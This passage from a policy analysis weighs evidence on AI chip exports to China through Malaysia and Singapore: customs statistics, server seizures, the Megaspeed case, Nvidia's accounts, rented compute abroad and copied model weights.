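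Singapore's investigators also look for breaches of Singapore's laws, not American ones. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said they had questioned Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis to prosecute, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Her release doesn't settle whether Megaspeed broke US export rules.

Malaysia publishes monthly trade figures, but the headline categories are broad. Figures from the Department of Statistics Malaysia for December 2025 imply that the country exported about 10 billion ringgit of electrical and electronic products to Singapore that month. A shipment of AI servers worth 50 million ringgit would be half a per cent of that.

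On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers containing AI chips, listed in the paperwork as electric components. Officials announced the seizure less than two weeks later but wouldn't reveal where the chips came from or where they were going, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials had disclosed similar details about 72 servers seized in June.

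Seizures also show why Malaysia's export figures may be wrong. If officers had accepted the false description of a seized shipment, any official record of it would have put it in the wrong category. But a few seizures aren't enough to work out how many other shipments got through.

The Malaysian government has had trouble identifying the buyers itself. Its trade minister told the Financial Times in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). In late November 2026 his successor was still urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian customers, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The same article reports that the government admitted it has no specific law against re-exporting chips. That admission is hard to reconcile with the permit Malaysia has required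 since July 2025 for exporting or transshipping advanced US chips.

Taiwan's monthly export statistics are the most useful official source for Taiwan because they cover servers near the start of their journey. They don't name the buyers, and it was Gigabyte that publicly traced the Shanghai system. The Rakyat Post says Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If the manufacturers have done so, the statistics should show a sharp fall in Taiwan's exports to those countries within a few months.

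### Which evidence comes in time

| Evidence | Does it show that chips moved? | Does it identify the end user? | When does it become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly customs statistics | Yes, but mixed with other goods | No | Within weeks or months |
| Nvidia's accounts | They show sales, not destinations | No | Every quarter |
| Estimates of smuggling | Only by inference | No | Months after the period they cover |
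| Serial numbers | Yes, for particular systems | They may show the site | About a year after shipment for the Shanghai system |
| Court cases | Yes, if the court accepts the evidence | Sometimes | Often more than a year later |
| Customs seizures | They show an attempt | Not in Malaysia's announcements | Two or three weeks later |

Customs statistics and company accounts come out soon enough to affect policy towards a country. A jump in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, for instance, could persuade BIS to check more Malaysian buyers while most of the orders were still to come. But officials couldn't use it to decide which licence to refuse, because the evidence that identifies particular buyers usually arrives after they have the chips.

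None of this evidence can show how many of the H200s approved for China have arrived. The published trade categories also include other computers, and a fall in Nvidia's Chinese revenue wouldn't show which buyers hadn't received chips. If BIS published a total from exporters' declarations, outsiders could at least use this evidence to check whether that total was plausible.

Early evidence also doesn't guarantee action. BIS was suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024 and detailed press reports appeared in 2025, yet the company could legally keep buying from other suppliers until BIS added it to the Entity List. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary kept importing Nvidia hardware into 2026, after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

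### Remote use and copied weights

All the estimates above concern chips that physically moved. Epoch's smuggling figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal when Epoch made the estimate. Customs figures don't show these rentals either. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, American officials need something like a customer-identification scheme to understand such use.

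Reporters have sometimes found out who will use a data centre. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that a site due to open in Malaysia in 2027 would supply computing power to a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The report came early enough for officials to intervene, but it depended on reporters learning about one project and couldn't show how much computing power Chinese companies rent across the region.

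In an earlier case, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, used Nvidia chips there to build AI models and planned to take the model weights home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Malaysia investigated and found no evidence of illegal trade in advanced chips (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*).

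The Malaysian finding and the newspaper's report could both be true, since the chips might never have left the data centre. Customs statistics, Nvidia's accounts and a count of chips would not show that the weights had gone to China. Outsiders might recognise a copied model if its new owner offered it to the public and its answers closely resembled the original's, but they would probably never know about a copy that the owner kept for its own use.
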